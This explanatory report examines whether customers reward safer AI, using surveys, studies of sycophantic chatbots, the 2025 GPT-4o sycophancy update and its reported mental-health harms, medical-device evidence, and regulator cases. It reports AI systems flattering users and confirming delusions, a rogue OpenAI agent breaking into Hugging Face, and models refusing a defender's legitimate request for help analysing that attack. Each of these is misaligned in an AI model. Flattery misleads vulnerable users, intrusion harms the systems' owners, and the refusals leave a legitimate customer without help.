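What people say they want from AI is weak evidence that they will choose a safer product or pay more for it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that in one international survey, people asked what they expected of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But when Naveed and Fain tested an assistant that put accuracy first, people liked it less than an ordinary one.

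### What users would pay for privacy

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated how much people would pay to have some of these wishes met. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the supplier trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

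Because price and features varied independently, Zou could compare their effects. Adding $1 to the price made participants about 1 percentage point less likely to pick a subscription. A promise that nobody would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to pick it, so the promise was worth about $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. The value of avoiding human reviewers rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

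Nobody in the experiment paid these amounts. More than 80% of the participants were concerned about how suppliers used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know had taken more protective measures, such as deleting their history, and knowing made about twice as much difference as one more point of concern on a five-point scale. This may mean that users cannot reward a practice they have not heard about, as Akerlof's theory suggests, or that the people who care most look up what suppliers do.

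The $11.20 is also a poor guide to what people would pay for safety, because the experiment measured the value they put on privacy. A promise of privacy is easy to understand and mostly benefits the person who pays for it. To value a lower rate of false diagnoses, people would have to weigh a small chance of harm to somebody else. Zou works for a private company, Profound.

Zou also asked people why they had decided against using AI for particular tasks. The main reason was distrust for companionship, concern about data for personal advice, and cost for coding, work and factual questions. A supplier trying to win hesitant customers for those last three uses would probably do better to cut its price than to reduce errors.

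An older German experiment had similar results. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price*, asked people to choose between personal AI assistants with different features. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but minor costs offset that value. They hardly cared how much energy it used. This would be expected if customers ignore externalities, since an explanation helps the user, while most of the benefit of saving energy goes to other people. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable and sustainable AI, and that regulation was needed.

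Price also mattered in *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), which asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots, from administrative help to romance. Privacy affected their interest, but making the product free raised it sharply. That increase was smaller for friendship and romance.

Trust does not seem to translate into market share either. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. When Claude was compared with Google's Gemini, the figure was 66%. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Most people had little basis for comparing them, because only about a third had used Claude in the past month. Of the people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants,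 compared with 76% of its users. Zou's survey can't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to try it.

### Whether users want to be flattered

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users and flatters them even when they are wrong. Sycophancy is a useful test of demand for safer AI because users may find the safer product less pleasant.

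In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one that supported their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice.

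Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned people to talk to one of the assistants, or to none, for three weeks. Those who talked to the supportive assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Someone choosing an assistant after a few minutes of conversation could hardly anticipate this difference.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a few minutes with a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary consumer product, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.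 After each conversation, they rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. For a random 1% of participants, the answer determined which chatbot they got.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised favoured the user's leaning. The extra instructions raised that share to 77%. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this could be due to chance. Having a newer model mattered more to them, as they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

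Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people may still like flattery but already get as much of it as they want. All 54 other models the researchers tested also favoured the user's side, and sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024. Sycophancy also did less damage than most of the experts they surveyed had expected. On average, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Most of the decisions involved small sums of money, though, and people in a personal crisis might react differently.

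Naveed and Fain tested both less and more flattery than usual, which helps reconcile these results. They used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and changed only its instructions. The table omits a fourth, mildly flattering version.

| Version | Agreed with users' stated opinions | Accuracy when users pushed back | Ratings compared with the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lower for respect, satisfaction and trust |
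| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% | |
| Strongly flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference |

The first two columns of figures come from standard tests of the model, and the ratings come from 200 people who discussed public policy with it and 198 who asked it for feedback on emails. Only about 50 people in each study used each version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. They found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails.

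If these results hold more widely, a supplier has no commercial reason to make its assistant more flattering than assistants already are. It would, however, lose users' approval by making the assistant more accurate under pressure, so r, in the first section's notation, would be negative for that safety measure. Competition would keep flattery at the level users like, even if a lower level would serve them better.

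### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 that went past that level. It gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them on measures such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

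Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

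The update reached all users by 25 April. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about that problem. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. This return rate had by then become an important measure of success at the company.

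Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this when one goal is easy to measure and another is not. OpenAI had data on how often users came back, but only its testers' impressions of whether the model was good for users.

The episode also partly supports the opposing view. Users complained at once, and the company withdrew the update within days without an order from a regulator. But the fault was one that users could see. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding, and kept it as the default for months.

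Users whom a chatbot harms by flattering them may not complain, and those whose delusions it confirms may give it the highest rating. A hospital that can't judge its AI scribe at least has no reason to like the errors. By March 2025, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some families have since sued.

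### Code Orange

OpenAI made ChatGPT safer during the rest of 2025. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. The charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to search conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, encouraged users to take breaks and offered to alert parents if their children were planning to hurt themselves.

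Some users thought the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

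The message is good evidence that managers thought a safety improvement had driven customers away, but it does not show that OpenAI gave up the improvement to win them back. The company let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid", and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations. Altman said this was possible because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". A friendlier tone is not necessarily dangerous if the model still recognises a person in distress. But OpenAI announced the erotic conversations before it said it would ask a new council of outside experts how such conversations might affect users.

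OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but the return rate also rises when a lonely person cannot stop talking to it. An earlier study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused their problems, or people with problems may have used it more.

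After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to tell users about known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### What business buyers ask for

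Businesses have more to lose from a bad AI product than most consumers, and they employ people to compare suppliers. The research firm Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they chose AI vendors. The most common answer was expertise and experience with AI (52%), followed by data handling and privacy controls (51%), while 45% named price. Buyers who worry about data are mostly protecting their own business, so the survey is weaker evidence that they care about harm to other people, such as the patients in a hospital that buys an AI scribe.

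Businesses also take more care over AI than over other purchases. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* reports that 14 people typically take part in buying a product with generative AI features, compared with seven for one without. More than 60% of business buyers pay for some kind of trial. This scrutiny gives suppliers a reason to fix common faults, but a trial is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

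A buyer can also demand safety in its contract, as NHS England wants hospitals to do with AI scribes. But a right to check the product's performance pressures the supplier only if the hospital has staff to check it and could manage without the product if the results were bad.

In a poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 81% expected to rely on at least two providers of language models in 2026. A firm that uses two providers can punish one by sending more work to the other. But 93% said that different models were better at different jobs, so performance may be the main reason for using several. The venture capital firm a16z, which also surveyed chief information officers, reports that switching costs are rising and that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models because they work well enough.

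In press reports from 2026, businesses switched AI models, or prepared to, for reasons other than harm to users. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the American government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to them. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* quotes security specialists who advised businesses to prepare replacements in case they lost access again. According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their work on Chinese models that cost 60–90% less than American ones.

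Safeguards can drive customers away. In July 2026 an AI agent, later found to be OpenAI's, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. When Hugging Face sought help analysing the attack, leading American models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

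The refusals protected possible victims of other attacks, who were not OpenAI's customers, but denied help to a customer with a legitimate need. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users fewer restrictions. Checking who its customers are could let a supplier keep most of the protection and lose less business, but the supplier has to pay for the checks.

### Whether Anthropic grew because of safety

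Anthropic's success is the most obvious evidence that customers reward safety, since the company has built its reputation on it, but that success may also reflect Claude's popularity with programmers. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39% and almost five times Claude's share of users overall. If safety were the main attraction, Claude should also do well where bad advice could hurt the user, but Zou found that people used it significantly less for companionship than for coding.

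Among businesses too, coding accounted for a large part of the increase in Anthropic's share of AI spending, according to a16z, even though its survey of chief information officers left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools. The officers were also impressed by improvements in Claude's writing, reasoning and analysis.

Zou found that 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, the highest share of any assistant. This is weak evidence that customers pay for trustworthiness, because 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan too. Claude's main users also had higher incomes than Gemini's, and 11% of all Claude users had a plan that an employer or school paid for.

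Consumers moved to Claude in early 2026 over a question of principle. Anthropic had refused to work with the American Department of War on the department's terms, and OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). On 28 February, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app as on the day before, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store.

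Claude had entered the top ten two weeks earlier, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, according to the news site 9to5Mac. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so even a large protest might have made little difference. When Zou ran the survey four months later, ChatGPT was the main assistant for more than eight times as many people as Claude was. The boycott suggests that some consumers will punish a supplier when its conduct is in the news and a rival's app is free to download. However, these consumers objected to a military contract and had learned nothing new about which assistant was less likely to harm them.

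Coding ability and safety also overlap. A company that lets a model change its software wants one that follows instructions and does not delete the wrong files, and it may call that either competence or safety. Some buyers may also have chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety when other models wrote equally good code. To measure the effect of that reputation, researchers could repeat Zou's experiment with business buyers and vary the model's safety record along with its coding ability and price.

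## What independent tests of AI products have found

A supplier has little to fear from testing if its product is likely to pass. The earlier example of strategic ignorance used an invented 30% chance of failure. Outsiders have tested enough real AI products to show where suppliers' claims tend to fail and how a bad result harms the supplier.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat more successfully if they catch it early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

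Researchers often judge such a model by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

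The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so only about one in eight flagged patients had it. These errors are faults of both efficacy and safety, because a hospital that relies on the model may treat a missed patient too late, and false alarms take nurses away from other patients.

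The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals. The Michigan team also excluded scores that came after staff had already intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that counts those orders can score well without giving the doctor new information.

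Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 sepsis stays, which is a real benefit if the hospital can handle the alerts. Epic also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system that used the model and by 7% at Yale. But hospitals that install a sepsis model are often trying to improve sepsis treatment in other ways too, so the model may not account for all of the decline.

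Other outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore had to test the model on its own patients rather than rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's.

Epic had also given hospitals a financial reason to use its models, unrelated to their accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* says the health news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Hospitals also had to make other technical upgrades to qualify for some of these payments.

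In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. It also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard that the company said had not existed when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They found that the new version did much better than the old one on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results largely confirmed the supplier's.

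The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Those patients developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip that step. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

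Epic seems to have lost little business over the first model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the replacement came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model, compared with 95 using the new one. Some may have tested the old model and found it worked well enough for them. But a published failure does not seem to be enough to make customers switch, even when the same supplier offers something better.

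### How much evidence cleared devices have

Studies of every AI device that the FDA has allowed on the market give a better picture of the typical medical product than studies of Epic's model, a single product that researchers chose to examine. Nearly all of these devices came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not require the maker to run a new study of such a device on patients.

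Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, of which 12 had posted results. Three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, while most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

These figures probably understate how much testing took place. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that the summaries left out. A supplier can also learn a lot about a tool that reads X-rays by running it on old X-rays, without registering a trial. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted studies of this broader kind. Of 903 devices, 505 had such a study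 and 218 did not, and the researchers could not tell for the other 180. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* points out that some companies may also have given the FDA evidence that it did not publish. Hospitals can't use that evidence to choose between products.

Many of these suppliers have little to gain from a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a young company mainly for obtaining FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. The researchers did not measure how much either incentive matters.

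### How often suppliers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI medical devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once by November 2024. There were 182 recalls in all, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of that gap may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

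Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This is what we would expect if testing catches faults before release. Ren and colleagues, who found 43 recalled devices, had less clear results. Before adjustment, suppliers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. Both estimates were so uncertain that the true difference could be zero.

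Hardware explains some of the raw difference. Suppliers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Recalling a scanner for a faulty part is not evidence about the quality of its AI. Software companies can also often fix faults with updates that aren't labelled as recalls.

Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch faster, which would fit the view that competition on speed reduces safety. However, listed companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault, and they may have more staff to investigate complaints. A high recall rate can therefore reflect active safety management as well as a bad product.

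The recall rate of 5% or 6% covers only the AI devices in which someone found a fault that led to a recall, so the other 95% or so are not necessarily safe. A false alarm is easy to notice, but a tool that misses one tumour in 50 could stay on sale for years if doctors never compare its results with what happened to the patients.

### When suppliers test their own products

Some suppliers volunteer for tests that might embarrass them. MHRA runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which suppliers and officials work out how the rules for medical devices should apply to AI. For the second phase, which ended in March 2026, 51 suppliers applied and MHRA chose seven products, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Only three of the seven went through practical testing, while workshops covered the other four.

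These tests were not independent. MHRA advised on the methods, but the suppliers ran all of the tests and analysed the results themselves (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, 2026). The results are still informative because a supplier has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

Tortus tested whether its AI scribe wrote things it was not supposed to write, such as a diagnosis that nobody had made. It found possible examples in about 39% of notes from real consultations when the scribe had no safeguards, and in 20% when it did. When Tortus divided each note into short chunks of text, it found the same problem in 2.9% of chunks without its filter for invented content and 1.3% with it. The two sets of figures would be consistent if a typical note had about 17 chunks and the errors were spread at random. A supplier could therefore describe the same scribe as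 going wrong 1.3% or 20% of the time, and a hospital comparing two scribes would need to know which measure each supplier had used.

The scribe also did worse in real use than in the laboratory. With the filter on, about 0.2% of the content of notes from simulated consultations had no basis in what people had said, compared with 1.1% for real consultations. A second safeguard, meant to stop users from giving the scribe improper instructions, worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in practice, because real doctors were not trying to misuse the tool. MHRA concluded that suppliers may prepare for conditions that rarely occur while missing the variety of normal use.

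Tortus took a commercial risk by publishing these results. It sells the scribe as a device in the lowest risk class, for which suppliers certify themselves, and a tool that influences diagnosis could belong in a higher class with stricter requirements. But publishing also let it show that its filter worked, and taking part in the tests gave it a chance to influence the rules. The MHRA later decided that tools which only summarise consultations are not medical devices, which reduced the risk for scribe suppliers in general.

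Testing can also suggest that a product outperforms the people it assists. Octopath, another product in the programme, searches images of tissue for dividing cells, which can be a sign of cancer. In the workshop, its supplier reported that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. If so, a test that treated the pathologists' count as correct would have counted those correct detections as errors. The product's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week.

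### Claims that regulators and cities have challenged

Outside medicine, the best-documented failures are mostly cases where an authority challenged a supplier's advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought the cases against Evolv and Workado, and the Texas attorney general brought the one against Pieces Technologies. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

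| Product | Supplier's claim | What investigators said | Consequence | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv's weapons scanners | Detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed some weapons in schools and flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts (2024) | Both |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | Must have evidence for its claims and notify customers (2025) | Efficacy |
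| Pieces' summaries of hospital records | Less than one severe hallucination per 100,000 | The claim was probably inaccurate | Must explain how it measures errors (2024) | Safety |
| ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors in Chicago | 97% accurate | Police found evidence of a gun crime after 9% of alerts | The city let the contract end (2024) | Both |

Evolv's scanners are an example of how a product that works poorly can become dangerous. According to the FTC, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Schools can make the scanners more sensitive, but the scanners then stop more children who are carrying nothing dangerous and lose much of their advantage over ordinary metal detectors. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanners had missed large knives in 42% of attempts during outside testing, and that the public version of the testers' report omitted this. If so,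 Evolv's customers had the problem described earlier of being unable to tell a supplier with bad results from one with no results.

Workado's detector performed poorly because it was used on kinds of text it hadn't been trained for. The FTC said the company had trained or adjusted the model only for academic writing but advertised it for other kinds of text as well. On an equal mixture of human and AI writing, 53% accuracy would be barely better than chance. The detector could also harm people who had never bought it, such as a writer whose client wrongly accuses her of using AI.

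By the rule of three, proving Pieces's claim would have taken 300,000 summaries without a severe error, which would cost $2.5 million to check at the invented rates used earlier. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The case shows that the supplier's evidence was in doubt, but it does not establish that the summaries were dangerous, because the settlement gives no better estimate of the error rate.

ShotSpotter uses sensors to detect gunfire and alert the police. Neither of its figures in the table is a good measure of accuracy. The 97% came from an analysis that the supplier commissioned, which relied on police departments to report mistakes, so unreported errors counted as successes. The 9% comes from Chicago's inspector general, who examined about 50,000 alerts from 2020 and 2021. That figure may be too low, because a person can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and officers may then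 find nothing.

The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied how the alerts affected policing in Chicago by comparing police districts before and after they got the sensors. With the sensors in place, officers set off about a minute later for urgent emergency calls, apparently because the alerts kept them busy. A test of the sensors alone would not have revealed this delay. The mayor had promised during his election campaign to end the contract, so the results may not have been the reason he did.

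None of the settlements with Evolv, Workado and Pieces included a fine. The settlements may have reduced the companies' sales, but a supplier that made a doubtful claim could often expect to keep the income from it and pay mainly for lawyers and new marketing.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo is the clearest example of a supplier that gains from publishing evidence of safety. It publishes comparisons of its driverless taxis with human drivers, including the 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes described earlier. Waymo needs permission to operate and willing passengers, and a good safety record helps with both. These comparisons are claims about safety, but people also have to trust a taxi for it to be useful as a product.

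Outsiders can check part of Waymo's safety record. Since 2021 the American government has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, so Waymo can't leave out the bad ones. Staff of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those human drivers would have generated. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Because some human drivers have old cars without modern safety features, they also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models. The reductions were 86% and 90%.

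Still, these comparisons rely on researchers' estimates of how many human crashes are missing from the official figures, because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Researchers also have to choose human drivers who drove on similar roads. Waymo's staff helped make these judgments, though errors in them would have to be very large to explain a difference of 80% or more.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software that December, but only after people outside the company had pressed for a repair.

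Car crashes are harder to hide than errors in medical notes, and insurers' records show how often human drivers crash. Hospitals rarely know how many mistakes their doctors' own notes contain, so a supplier with an excellent AI scribe would find it much harder than Waymo has to profit from evidence that its product is safe.

### What can be inferred about typical products

Outsiders mostly investigate AI products that people have complained about, so the products they test are not typical. As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 AI products on sale and 100 have a serious fault. If outsiders tested 20 of the faulty products and nine of the others, they would find a serious fault in 69% of those 29 products, even though only 10% of all products had one.

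Suppliers' own publications, by contrast, make their products look safer than they are. If suppliers privately tested 200 of these products, they would find about 20 with serious faults. If they then published all 180 good results but only two of the bad ones, about 1% of the published tests would report a serious fault. Drug companies have been accused of similar selective publication. Abulibdeh and colleagues believe that suppliers of medical AI seldom publish negative or inconclusive results, but their figures cannot prove it, because some of the 22 trials without posted results may not have finished.

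The studies of FDA-cleared devices largely avoid this problem because they include every device on the list. They support the conclusion that there is little public evidence that a typical cleared device helps patients, but they don't show that it harms them or fails to do its job. Products outside medicine have no comparable list, and a few settlements with regulators can't show how common exaggerated claims are.

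The individual cases mainly show how claims go wrong. Epic's figures depended on its definition of sepsis, Workado's on the kind of text, ShotSpotter's on who reported the errors, and Tortus's on whether the tests used real or simulated consultations. A buyer can therefore expect a typical product to perform somewhat worse in use than in the supplier's tests, though nobody can estimate from these cases how much worse. This does not always happen, as the second Epic model shows.

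The known penalties that Epic, Evolv, Workado and Pieces faced for bad results were small enough that most suppliers could survive them. Suppliers still have reason to fear tests that apply the buyer's definition of success under the buyer's conditions, but a supplier that refuses to test is more likely to be protecting its next few sales than its survival.

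## How medicines regulation made sellers pay for proof

An AI supplier that can sell without evidence, and that loses little when other people's tests turn out badly, has little reason to pay for its own tests. Drug companies could once sell without evidence too. In 1891 a British company advertised the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes, and promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) recounts how a Mrs Carlill caught influenza, sued for the money and won. The maker then doubled the reward and claimed that the ball could cure eighteen more ailments. According to Katz, most medicines on sale in Britain and America at the time were useless, and the few that worked were hard to tell from the rest.

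American law now forbids a company to sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA that the drug is safe and works. In the earlier example of a $10 million sale, a rule like this would make testing the more profitable choice, because the supplier could not sell the product without testing it.

### From proof of safety to proof of efficacy

In 1937 an untested drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress passed a law that required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The law did not require evidence that drugs worked. But FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that the agency sometimes demanded such evidence for drugs to treat deadly diseases that already had an effective treatment, because it considered using a worthless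 drug instead to be unsafe.

The next change followed the thalidomide disaster. A German company had introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. When the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused because there was too little clinical evidence. In 1961 foreign health officials linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. Merrell had distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of these defects in the United States.

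In 1962 Congress required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of efficacy from well-controlled trials run by qualified experts. The FDA also had to approve each drug before it could be sold, so a company with no evidence could no longer get a drug onto the market just by waiting. The old law had been enough to keep thalidomide, an unsafe drug, off general sale in America. The efficacy requirement addressed a different problem, drugs sold without good evidence that they worked, which a review of older drugs soon revealed.

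The FDA had approved drugs for safety alone since 1938, and about 4,000 of these drugs were still on the market. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined the companies' evidence for about 3,400 of them, with some 16,000 approved uses. The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and 40% of the uses fell short of "effective". Companies could then supply better evidence or contest the findings in hearings and in court. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided.

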